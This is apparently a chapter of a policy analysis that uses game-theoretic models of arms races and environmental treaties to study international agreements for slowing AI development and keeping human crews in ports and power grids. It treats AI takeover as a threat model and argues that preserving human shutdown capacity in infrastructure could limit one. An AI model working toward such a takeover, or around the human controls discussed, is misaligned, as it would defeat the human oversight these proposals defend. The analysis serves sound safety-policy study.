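Much of the disagreement between the models comes from different assumptions about what a winner gains. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates its trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back best whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

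The argument depends on the lone racer's payoff being only 2. The reason given for this low payoff is that any AI powerful enough to defeat every rival army would also gravely threaten the state that built it. A government that expected to keep control of its AI might put the payoff for winning above 10, and the game would then become a prisoners' dilemma. Even if the lone racer still got 2, lowering the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 3 would raise the required trust from one in nine to one in two.

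Roussel and colleagues vary the size of the prize. The range given earlier for their assurance game, in which a catastrophe is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good, assumes that the winner takes everything. If a safe loser instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, their formulas give limits of about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but the technological uncertainty doubles, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that can't be confident of winning has less reason to take risks.

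Their model also assumes that if both states pause, the race becomes safe but one of them still wins. The state that is ahead can therefore hold back and still expect to win. Suppose it would win an evenly run race nine times in ten, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then holds back whatever its rival does, but the laggard always races, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to about 33 percent.

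In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, the leader is the reluctant party, because the agreement preserves the balance of power and so requires the leader to give up its expected victory. With an 80 percent chance of winning and a prize worth 1.5, the leader would join only if it thought a race had more than a 17 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. They suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. Negotiators would therefore need to know whether a limit would freeze the leader's advantage or remove it before they could tell who was likely to resist.

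The models also assume that one firm or country can create most or all of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a single accelerating country is enough to cause the full shared harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on the winner's policy. It is 15 percent when two equal states race and about 12 percent when only one does. These assumptions are close to the weakest-link rule, so the results would be a poor guide if an AI takeover needed automated infrastructure in many countries.

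In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, cooperation gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI progress until it does. For example, in a prisoners' dilemma, racing alone for AGI might be worth 2 more than caution but add 1 in shared costs. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, two cautious countries will stay cautious if ordinary progress earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than it would earn a lone racer. If the chance is 50 percent, that advantage must be at least 1.

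### When states can sabotage each other

Root starts from a prisoners' dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, the possibility of striking first, and the prospect of sudden breakthrough weapons all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems with harmful aims.

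In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated play can help cautious countries cooperate, while Root finds the opposite. The results probably differ because countries in Abraham and colleagues' model can only speed up or carry on as before, whereas those in Root's can also damage a rival, and repeated contact gives them more opportunities to do it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes sabotage as a possible source of stability. Rivals would disable any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, and the threat of this would deter such attempts, much as nuclear powers deter one another by threatening retaliation. The threat would work best if nobody had to carry it out, but in Root's basic game both states do.

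The risk of sabotage gives a state some reason to keep human crews in its infrastructure anyway, since a port with trained dockers and manual controls could still move some cargo after a cyberattack.

### Proposals from AI companies

Some leaders of the AI race have described their position in terms that fit an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

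In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, a proposal very close to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

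OpenAI's chief scientist later urged industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). The limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes and require safeguards before each increase in capability.

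These proposals, like governments' speeches, are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a company that meant to cheat could make them too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a way to test whether a leader is sincere. When firms in the model pace, the leader slows down first and lets its rival catch up. An agreement that slowed everyone's progress equally would preserve the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. A leading company that supported a ceiling would therefore be giving up more than one that asked everyone to slow down at the same rate. An automation limit is also a ceiling, so the most automated countries would have the most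 to lose.

### From AI laboratories to ports and power grids

These models apply only partly to infrastructure, where finishing first brings no decisive advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint becomes much easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. If that advantage is worth less than about 39 percent of a complete victory, each of two equal states holds back as long as the other does, even if both think a catastrophe is no worse than winning nothing. Below about 10 percent, each holds back whatever the other does. These figures assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk. At a risk of 1.5 percent, the 39 percent threshold falls to about 22 percent, which is probably still much more than a state would gain by being first to automate its container cranes.

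Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs also fall when the gains are smaller. Suppose automating at full speed adds 0.2 percent a year to a country's income and takes 0.1 percent from its rival's, each a hundredth of the figure for AI firms. If v stays at 1/2, the cutoffs become effective hazards of 0.05 and 0.1 percent a year. A government could then find pacing worthwhile even if it thought the yearly risk from an automation race was about one in two thousand.

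The stronger the rivalry between the states, β, the further apart the cutoffs are. A country that automates its waterworks takes almost nothing from its neighbours, so β is close to zero and the cutoffs nearly coincide. Depending on the hazard, either both countries prefer to automate or one will hold back without waiting for the other, so a treaty has little to coordinate. β is larger for ports that compete for transshipment, so there is a wider range of hazards at which each country would hold back only if the other did too.

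However, ordinary savings matter more when there is no prize to win. Suppose that if two countries both automate, each saves 1 unit a year until an AI capable of a takeover arrives, and then each loses 50 units because its infrastructure is automated. If such an AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, the expected loss is 5 units a year and both countries prefer restraint. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is only half a unit a year and both prefer to automate. A limit on automation is therefore harder to justify when a takeover is further off, even though a distant AGI makes cooperation easier in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

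A treaty would be easier to keep if its limit on automation rose as engineers learned to make AI systems trustworthy, because countries would give up less by complying. The running example requires people to hold half of the posts indefinitely, which resembles a safety level that hardly advances. Lowering v from 1/2 to nearly zero doubles both of Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. A rising limit helps only if it follows real progress in safety rather than pressure from port operators.

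Gradual change also makes slow detection less harmful, because a cheater needs years to build a useful lead. With the smaller gains above, a government that discounts the future at 3 percent a year and sees a hazard of 0.06 percent could tolerate a detection delay of about seven and a half years, so a yearly drill with foreign observers would be frequent enough. In the AI example, firms facing a hazard of 6 percent, in the same position relative to their cutoffs, could tolerate a delay of less than one year.

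The drill could be hard to inspect safely, though. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology isn't deeply integrated into the rest of society. A project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions, but ports and power grids are about as integrated as technology can be. An inspector who checks that a crew can shut down a power station also learns how to shut it down, so a government might reasonably prefer to let an independent body inspect and report only whether the crew passed.

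An automation limit would also need many more countries than the two in these models. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium works. Fudenberg and Koh note that the basic argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if everyone sees immediately when another stops. But this assumes that everyone is willing to respond, and small doubts about each partner add up, as they did in the ten-state weakest-link game. In *Racing to Ruin*, a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain, whereas one small country with two automated ports may not.

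## How many states would stay in an agreement

Most models of the AI race have two players, so if one state leaves an agreement, there is no agreement left for it to free-ride on. In a larger group, a state can leave and expect the others to keep to the agreement. Whether it leaves depends on how much protection the remaining members would still provide and how far they would relax their own limits in response.

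A stable coalition is one that no member wants to leave (internal stability) and no outsider wants to join (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many pollution models that use these tests. The early models typically predicted that two or three countries would join, and a later one found a maximum of four, however many countries shared the problem.

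### Why a fourth member would leave

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the standard result, and the same steps work for an automation limit. Suppose there are n identical states. Keeping x tenths of its grids and ports under human crews costs a state bx²/2, so each further tenth costs more than the last, as it would if the state began with the sites where crews are cheapest. Each tenth that any state keeps under human crews is worth c to every state, because it makes a takeover less likely.

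A state acting alone adds crews until the extra cost, bx, equals its own benefit, c, so it stops at x = c/b. A coalition of m members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member continues until bx = mc and adds (m − 1)c/b more crews than it would alone. Outsiders stay at c/b whatever the members do.

Now set b and c to 1. Each member adds m − 1 tenths. The additions made by the other m − 1 members are worth (m − 1)² to it, and its own addition costs it (m − 1)²/2 more than it gets back. Its net gain from the treaty is therefore (m − 1)²/2. If it left, the remaining m − 1 members would each add only m − 2 tenths, and the leaver would gain (m − 1)(m − 2) at no cost. Staying is at least as good when

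(m − 1)²/2 ≥ (m − 1)(m − 2), which means m ≤ 3.

| Members | Each member gains | A member that left would gain | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 | – |

A third member gains exactly as much by staying as by leaving, so coalitions of two and three are both stable. Other values of b and c multiply every number in the table by c²/b, which doesn't change the comparison. If every government became twice as afraid of a takeover, the members would keep twice as many crews, but the agreement would still have only three members.

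With ten states, the treaty's three members gain 2 each and the seven free riders outside it gain 6 each, for a total of 48. If all ten had joined and stayed, they would have gained 405 in total. The treaty captures about 12 percent of the possible gain, and seven-eighths of that goes to the free riders. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives a general formula for the share captured with n states, 12(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)²). With twenty states, the share falls to 3 percent.

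Karp and Simon also explain why the fourth state stays out. A state that joins must first raise its staffing to the level of the existing members, which lowers its payoff by (m − 2)²/2. Then all the members, who now have one more state's safety to consider, raise their staffing by another tenth each, which is worth half a unit to the newcomer. This gain stays the same as the treaty grows, but the loss from catching up grows quadratically with the number of members, and the two are equal at three members.

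A charge for leaving could hold a larger group together, as Grabisch and colleagues find in their own model. In the table, a charge of 1.5 would be enough to keep a fourth member, but a ten-member treaty would need a charge of 31.5, more than three-quarters of what each member gains from the treaty.

All of this assumes the sum rule, under which each crewed site reduces the danger by the same amount wherever it is. If states knew how many automated countries a takeover required, a treaty could include every state it needed, as in Barrett's model of catastrophes. But in the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of a tipping point strengthens free riding and shrinks the coalition.

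### Large treaties when there is little to gain

Some models predict large treaties, but mostly when cooperation achieves little. The ten-state example used earlier to introduce free riding shows why. In that example, each state that kept the limit lost 3 units by doing so, and every state gained 1 unit as a result.

Suppose the members of a treaty keep the limit only if they don't lose by it as a group. Three members break even, and if one left, the other two would stop keeping the limit, so none of them gains by leaving. A fourth member would gain by leaving, because the other three would still keep the limit. The stable treaty therefore has three members. The seven states outside it gain 3 units each, for a total of 21, compared with 70 if all ten states kept the limit. If keeping the limit cost each state 7 units instead of 3, the stable treaty would have seven members. The total gain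 would still be 21, but full cooperation would yield only 30. At a cost of 9, the treaty would have nine members, and full cooperation would yield 10.

Barrett found a similar pattern in 1994 with a more elaborate model, in which each further cut in pollution is worth less than the last. The signatories choose their cuts first, knowing that outsiders will cut less if the signatories cut more. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) gives a ten-country example in which a treaty of five is stable. The countries' total net benefit is 7,255 without a treaty, 7,279 with five members and 7,377 with full cooperation. The five-member treaty achieves only a fifth of the possible gain, and even full cooperation would raise the total by less than 2 percent. Without any treaty, the countries would already make 87 percent of the ideal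 cuts.

In the same example, two signatories would each cut much less than they would without a treaty, because the outsiders would make up most of the difference. An automation treaty could have the same problem if governments saw foreign crews as a substitute for their own, as they would under the best-shot rule.

### When restraint also loses business

Pollution models usually leave out rivalry, the advantage a state gains over competitors that automate less. The following extension adds rivalry to Harstad's model, using invented numbers. Staffing is the number of tenths of a state's sites that keep crews. Each state also receives e times its rivals' average staffing minus its own, so a state that keeps crews at two tenths more of its sites than its rivals' average loses 2e.

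Without a treaty, each further tenth of staffing gains a state c in safety but loses it e in business. The state therefore staffs x = (c − e)/b tenths, or keeps no crews if e is at least c. With b and c still equal to 1, raising the rivalry e from 0 to 0.5 cuts each state's staffing from one tenth to half a tenth.

In a treaty, some of the lost business goes to other members. Suppose there are ten states and one of the m members adds a tenth. It loses e, and each of the other nine states gains e/9. Since m − 1 of those nine are fellow members, the coalition as a whole loses only what goes to outsiders, which is e(10 − m)/9. It gains m in safety. Each member therefore keeps crews at

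x = m − e(10 − m)/9

tenths of its sites, or at none if this is negative.

A tenth kept by another state is now worth 1 + e/9 instead of 1, but that value cancels out when a member compares staying with leaving. While e is below 1, the limit is therefore still three members, and they still capture 12 percent of the possible gain. They start from a lower level, though, because every state keeps fewer crews on its own.

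Now let e be 9. No state keeps crews alone, and the formula for members becomes x = 2m − 10. Five members would keep none, because a further tenth would bring them 5 units of safety and lose them 5 units of business to the five outsiders. Six members keep two tenths each, with these results:

- All ten states get 12 units of safety from the twelve tenths.
- Each member pays 2 for its crews. Its nine rivals keep an average of 10/9 tenths, which is 8/9 less than its own two, so it also loses 9 × 8/9 = 8 units of business. It ends up with 2.
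- Each outsider's rivals keep an average of 12/9 tenths, so it gains 12 units of business as well as the 12 units of safety. It ends up with 24.

If a member left, the remaining five would dismiss their crews and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. If an outsider joined, it would get 8 instead of 24. A coalition of six is therefore stable, and no larger one is. The ten states get 6 × 2 + 4 × 24 = 108 units in total, compared with 500 if they all kept crews everywhere.

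When e is 9, the treaty has six members, twice as many as without rivalry, and it achieves 22 percent of the possible gain instead of 12. But the ten states are still worse off in total. They get 108 units with this treaty and 0 with none, whereas without rivalry they get 143 with a three-member treaty and 95 with none. These totals can be compared because business that one state loses goes to another, so rivalry cancels out of the sum. The six-member treaty also has to start all at once, since the first few signatories would achieve nothing.

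| Rivalry, e | Tenths crewed without a treaty | Stable size | Tenths crewed by each member | Total for all ten states, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 102 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 | 19 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 108 |
| 18 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 67 |

The total varies irregularly because it depends on how far the coalition's membership exceeds the minimum that makes keeping crews worthwhile. At e = 8, five members find it barely worthwhile to keep a few crews, and a sixth would rather free-ride on them. At e = 9, five members would achieve nothing, so the sixth has to stay. At the extreme of e = 81, even nine members would give up, so all ten stay and get the full 500. Negotiators couldn't measure rivalry well enough to rely on any of these figures.

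The outcome depends mostly on whether e is larger than c. A government's fears affect this, as does trade. If a government thinks human crews hardly reduce the danger, its c is very small, so even a little lost business could persuade it to keep no crews.

*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016), probably the closest published precedent, studies people who dislike earning less than free riders. In the all-or-nothing example with a cost of 3 units, suppose a state dislikes being one unit behind the others' average as much as losing a unit. By the paper's formula, it would refuse to join a treaty of three or four members and insist on at least five. Such preferences can make a treaty larger, but they can also prevent it, since a state that is needed may refuse to join. In the paper's laboratory experiments, groups formed profitable coalitions less often when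 free riders earned more relative to members, even though the number of members required stayed the same.

### Asking less of more states

The members in these models always choose the limit that is best for all of them together, which makes membership expensive. A less demanding treaty could attract more states. Harstad represents this by letting each member give the other members' benefits a weight w between 0 and 1. With b and c equal to 1, each member then adds w(m − 1) tenths, and the largest stable size becomes

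m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

At full weight, three states stay, as before. A weight of 2/9 is low enough for all ten to stay. Each then adds two tenths and gains 16 units. The total gain is 160 units out of a possible 405, more than three times what the three-state treaty achieves. Each member of the three-state treaty also adds two tenths, so the ten-state treaty's terms are modest only compared with the nine tenths that each of the ten states would ideally add.

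Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, considers an ambitious treaty that already has three members. In one example, no outsider gains by joining until the members relax the terms to count only about 65 percent of the damage they do to the group. The treaty then grows to five members, and the original three would gain even more by relaxing the terms further to attract others. Finus warns that states starting without a treaty might settle for modest terms that are worse than ambitious ones, though he thinks this unlikely. Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!*, also acknowledge that modest terms can't achieve the best possible outcome.

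Harstad uses this trade-off to explain the history of climate treaties. Only 37 countries accepted binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each chooses its own pledge and the pledges aren't legally binding. Harstad argues that broad, shallow terms made more sense by 2015 because emerging economies had made many more countries important. The pattern fits the model, but two treaties are weak evidence, and some governments may have joined the Paris Agreement because it required little beyond what they already planned.

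An automation treaty could require less of its members by covering fewer sites or by requiring smaller crews. Covering only the largest ports and grids would fit Harstad's model, in which each crewed site provides some protection. Smaller crews might provide no protection at all, whereas even a small cut in pollution does some good. If shutting down a port takes twenty people, keeping only ten there would cost ten salaries without making a shutdown possible.

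### Looking past the first exit

The tests for a stable coalition assume that a state considering whether to leave expects everyone else to stay. A farsighted government would ask what the others would do after it left. Harstad shows how this foresight changes the result when members can leave but can't return.

In the first table, each member of a treaty of five gains 8 units. If one leaves, the remaining four aren't stable, so a second leaves too. The first to leave then gains only 6, as an outsider to a treaty of three, so it does better to stay and five is stable. Treaties of six and seven are not stable, because one or two exits would leave a stable treaty of five, whose outsiders gain 20 each. A treaty of eight would also shrink to five if a member left, but its members gain 24.5 each by staying, so eight is stable. The next stable sizes are 13 and 20.

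With ten states, a farsighted treaty would therefore have eight members and achieve 308 of the possible 405 units of gain. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, find the same treaty sizes in a game where outsiders can form their own agreements. Under their rule, ten states split into groups of eight and two, which raises the gain to 325 units, or 80 percent. The two states form their group first because they can predict that the other eight will then stay together.

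Ray and Vohra assume that agreements are binding and that a coalition can't change its membership once it has formed, but sovereign states can't promise that. The farsighted argument also works best if other members quickly follow the first one to leave. Suppose the gains in the table are yearly and a member leaves the treaty of five. It gains 12 a year until the second exit and 6 a year afterwards, compared with 8 a year if it had stayed. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it does better by leaving whenever the second exit takes more than about eight years. Ports take years to automate, so the others might well respond that slowly.

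### Renewal dates and regional treaties

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) shows that the length of a treaty can also discourage free riding. In its model, a treaty limits emissions but leaves each country to decide how much to invest in green technology. A country with many wind farms can easily accept a strict limit, so the others will demand one at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest too little when a negotiation is approaching, which economists call the hold-up problem.

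A long treaty avoids the problem for years. If every expected member joins, they sign a long treaty. If one state stays out, the others may sign a short treaty in the hope that it will join the next one. Members invest less under a short treaty, and the extra pollution that results harms the state that stayed out as well as the members. That prospect makes joining more attractive.

Harstad gives a formula for the most members that would rather join than free-ride:

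3 + 2δ/(χ − δ).

Here δ is the discount factor, the weight a country puts on the next period relative to this one, and χ is the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy. If δ is 0.9 and χ is 1.2, nine countries can stay. If χ is 5, technology matters much less and the limit is back to three. (The formula applies when χ is larger than δ. The remaining members must also prefer the short treaty, which they do in both examples.)

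For an automation limit, training and manual controls would be the equivalent of green technology. A state with well-trained crews could cheaply keep them at more ports, so other states might ask it to do so when the treaty came up for renewal. But the hold-up problem disappears if states can invest after they have agreed on the limits. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of events in a way that removed the problem, the coalition was small again. If a country can train a port crew within a year of signing, a short treaty won't be much of a threat.

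States could sign several small treaties instead of one large one. In the example with b and c equal to 1, ten states could form three treaties of three members each, leaving one state out. No state would gain by leaving its group or switching to another. Each treaty creates 48 units of gain, for a total of 144, or 36 percent of the possible gain. In Osmani and Tol's model, two agreements also work far better than one when there are few countries and the damage from pollution is high.

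Regional treaties would suit ports that mainly compete with their neighbours. If a treaty covered both Rotterdam and Antwerp, a ship that switched from one to the other would still be using a port bound by the treaty. A treaty between only Rotterdam and Los Angeles would leave each exposed to competition from nearby ports that were not bound by it.

### A halfway measure

The limit of three also depends on how the cost of crews rises. Karp and Simon prove that with benefits like those in Harstad's model, no more than three states can stay if the cost of each further unit of restraint rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that rise slows beyond some point, a stable treaty can have any number of members. They think this slowing is common when countries can choose between technologies, and illustrate it with coal, gas and solar power stations.

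The same example can be applied to automation with invented numbers. Suppose keeping full crews costs a state 3.7 units and benefits every state, including itself, by 1 unit. If that is the only option, four states join. Now add a halfway measure, such as a small emergency team, that costs 0.6 units and gives half the protection. Six members would choose the halfway measure because it gives each a net benefit of 2.4 units, compared with 2.3 from full crews. Seven members would choose full crews, for a net benefit of 3.3 each. If one of the seven left, the other six would switch to the halfway measure and the state that left would get only 3, so all seven stay.

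A fallback can therefore make a treaty larger, because members can respond to an exit without giving up entirely. But a treaty of two states that use only the halfway measure is also stable, and it becomes the only stable treaty if the cost of full crews rises from 3.7 to 4.05. Karp and Simon warn that the stability of large treaties can be sensitive to the exact numbers.

### Whether a few infrastructure powers would be enough

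An agreement that keeps only three of ten identical states is a poor result, but three members could achieve much more if they owned most of the world's infrastructure. Suppose states differ only in size, and the cost of crews, the danger from automation and the loss from a takeover are all proportional to size. A coalition with 60 percent of the world's infrastructure would then keep crews at 60 percent of its sites. Three powers of equal size would still be just willing to stay in the agreement, and small countries would still prefer to free-ride.

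| Share held by each of three powers | Share of the possible gain that their treaty captures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 30% | 80% |

The first row shows ten identical states. In the other two rows, the rest is split among countries that own 1 percent each. Even without a treaty, large powers also staff a larger share of their sites than small countries do, because each bears more of the danger it creates. A power with 30 percent keeps crews at three tenths of its sites on its own and at nine tenths under the treaty.

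*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) finds something similar in a model of repeated cooperation. In the model, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition of intensive contributors, while a smaller leader forms a broader one. The obvious candidates for an automation treaty are the United States, China and the European Union. Harstad notes that an EU country can't easily opt out of a treaty that the other EU countries join, so the Union might act as one member. But nobody has measured what share of the relevant infrastructure these three control, and the share would differ between ports, power grids and chip factories.

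Their treaty would also be enough only if an AI needed something for a takeover that these powers alone could supply. If one medium-sized automated country outside the treaty was all it needed, the treaty would not prevent a takeover.

Other differences between states make cooperation harder. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, whose work Grabisch and colleagues review, found that large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that benefit greatly from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries contribute little, so enlarging the treaty hardly lowers emissions. The equivalent here would be a treaty with many signatories that expect to gain a lot from automation, don't fear a takeover and agree to almost nothing.

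Side payments could help bring in a state whose participation matters. Suppose a transshipment hub would lose 5 units by joining, even after counting its own added safety, and its restraint would be worth 4 units to each of three powers. If each power paid it 2, the hub would gain 1 and each power would gain 2. Harstad cites work by Barrett in which a large coalition can require such transfers when countries are very unequal.

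Payments don't solve the problem among identical states. A fourth state would join the three-member treaty for 1.5 units, which the original members could easily cover, since they would gain 7.5 between them. But each original member would then want to leave. To keep all four in, each would have to receive the 6 units it could get outside, or 24 in total, and the four have only 18 to share.

Even when there is enough money, each donor would rather the others paid. Finus notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, provides for transfers but had a large backlog of unpaid contributions. Harstad also cites a model by Hoel and Schneider in which transfers increase emissions. A state that expects to be paid for joining has less reason to join without payment, so offering to compensate ports for keeping their dockers might lead some governments to stay out until they are paid.

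A treaty among three powers would also need every member to stay. If each held 30 percent of the world's infrastructure and one left, the other two would reduce the share of their sites with crews from 90 percent to 60 percent, and the one that left would reduce its share to 30 percent. A power could do better by staying in the treaty and secretly automating than by leaving, since the other two would keep crews at 90 percent of their sites until they found out.

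## When the threat to punish a defector is credible

Harstad argues that compliance can be harder to achieve than participation, because the other members keep their crews until they discover that one has cheated. The simplest deterrent is a threat that if one state automates, all the others will too. This works only if a would-be cheater cares enough about the future and believes the others would carry out the threat.

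### How patient a cheater has to be

In Harstad's model with b and c set to 1, each member of a treaty of m states gains (m − 1)²/2 per period. A member that secretly dismisses its extra crews gains (m − 1)² for one period, which is the full value to it of the others' extra crews. The others then find out and go back to what they would do without a treaty, so the cheater gains nothing from then on.

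Let δ again be the discount factor. Complying forever is worth (m − 1)²/2 divided by 1 − δ. This is at least as much as the cheater's single gain when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The number of members cancels out. A period is the time a cheater can go unpunished. A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year gives a weight of one half to something about 14 years away, so the threat deters it if the others respond within 14 years. A government that is anxious about the next election and discounts at 20 percent a year is deterred only if it expects a response in less than four years.

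Milder terms make compliance easier. In the modest ten-state treaty described earlier, each member adds two tenths, and a discount factor of 1/9 is enough to sustain compliance. A three-member treaty that requires the same two tenths needs a discount factor of 1/2, because a cheater has fewer partners to lose. Adding members to a treaty with fixed terms therefore makes cheating less attractive.

Harstad also allows for cheating that the others may miss and for punishment that ends. Let q be the chance that they notice and T the number of periods for which they punish. With jointly optimal terms, the condition becomes

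δ(1 + q) − qδᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

| Chance that the others notice | Length of punishment | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Forever | 0.50 |
| Certain | 2 periods | 0.62 |
| Certain | 1 period | Not possible below 1 |
| One half | Forever | 0.67 |
| One half | 3 periods | 0.81 |
| One half | 2 periods | Not possible below 1 |

Cheating for one period brings an extra gain equal to one period's benefit from the treaty. To be deterred, the cheater must expect to lose more than one period of cooperation, so q times T must be greater than 1.

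Patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon points out in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* that states which care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce but have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Patient governments might therefore keep to an automation limit but take years to agree on one.

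### Why the punishers might forgive

The threat to automate forever is weak because, once a state has been caught cheating, everyone would do better by forgiving it and starting again. If a state expects to be forgiven, the threat won't deter it from cheating. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the punishers don't prefer to call it off when it is due.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, looks for credible punishments. Under the strategy he studies, called Getting-Even, a state that has cheated for one period must then restrain itself for one period while all the others defect. Everyone then cooperates again. This is much more forgiving than a threat to automate forever, but it still fails in large groups.

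Suppose ten states can each keep human crews at a cost of 3.5 units, and each state that does so gives every state, including itself, 1 unit of safety. If all ten keep human crews, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If one state cheats by automating, it gets 9. To punish it, the other nine automate for a period while the cheater goes back to human crews, and each of the nine gets only the 1 unit that the cheater's crews provide. Each would get 6.5 by forgiving the cheater instead, so they forgive it.

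With N states in the treaty, each punisher gets N − 3.5 from forgiving the defector and 1 from punishing it. Punishers therefore prefer to punish only if N is below 4.5, so the largest treaty that can enforce itself in this way has four members, each gaining half a unit from cooperating. If crews cost 9 units instead of 3.5, all ten states could enforce full cooperation, but each would gain only 1 unit from it. As in the models of joining, large treaties hold together when their members gain little from cooperating.

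Barrett concludes that the real difficulty is deterring free riders and that, once they are deterred, compliance "comes free of charge". A cheater can harm the others no more than it would by leaving the treaty, so a threat strong enough to prevent exit also prevents cheating. This seems to contradict Harstad, but Barrett assumes that states hardly discount the future, so a cheater's gains before anyone notices count for very little. Harstad's assumption is safer for a port that could run without dockers for several years before inspectors found out.

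Some scholars doubt that treaties need such threats. Barrett describes a dispute in which Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states mostly obey treaties because international norms require it, and that sanctions are rare and tend not to work. George Downs and colleagues reply that states obey because most treaties require little that they wouldn't do anyway. To test the importance of norms, Barrett assumes that every signatory always complies. Even then, the treaty in the example above still has four members, because no norm obliges a state to sign.

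### Letting only a few states punish

In 2008, Froyn and Hovi proposed getting around this limit by letting only some of the members punish a defector. Fujita and Takashima (2016) set out the conditions for this in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, and the ten-state example meets them.

Suppose that after a state cheats, only three others punish it by automating for a period. The cheater and the remaining six keep their crews, so seven states are restraining themselves. Each punisher then gets 7 units, with nothing deducted for crews. That is more than the 6.5 it would get by forgiving the cheater, so the threat is credible.

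It also deters cheating if states are patient enough. A state that complies gets 6.5 now and 6.5 in the next period. A state that cheats gets 9 now and 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 in the next period. Complying is at least as good when

6.5 + 6.5δ ≥ 9 + 3.5δ, which means δ ≥ 0.83.

Punishment works only with exactly three punishers. Two would take only 2 units from the cheater, less than the 2.5 it gains by cheating. Four would get 6 each by punishing, so they would rather forgive. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a discount factor of 0.83 corresponds to a period of about three years and nine months, much shorter than the 14 years that were enough when the others threatened to automate forever.

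In *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (2006), Asheim, Froyn and colleagues instead divide the states between two regional treaties, and only members of the cheater's own treaty punish it. With the same numbers, each treaty can sustain four members, so eight of the ten states keep their crews. Fujita and Takashima also describe a "consensus treaty" proposed by Barrett, which every state joins but does only part of what would be best. Each state here would provide about 40 percent of full restraint.

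| Arrangement | States that restrain | Total gain per period, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty, all other members punish | 4 | 26 |
| Consensus treaty | 10, at about 40 percent | 26 |
| Two regional treaties | 8 | 52 |
| One treaty, three members punish | 10 | 65 |

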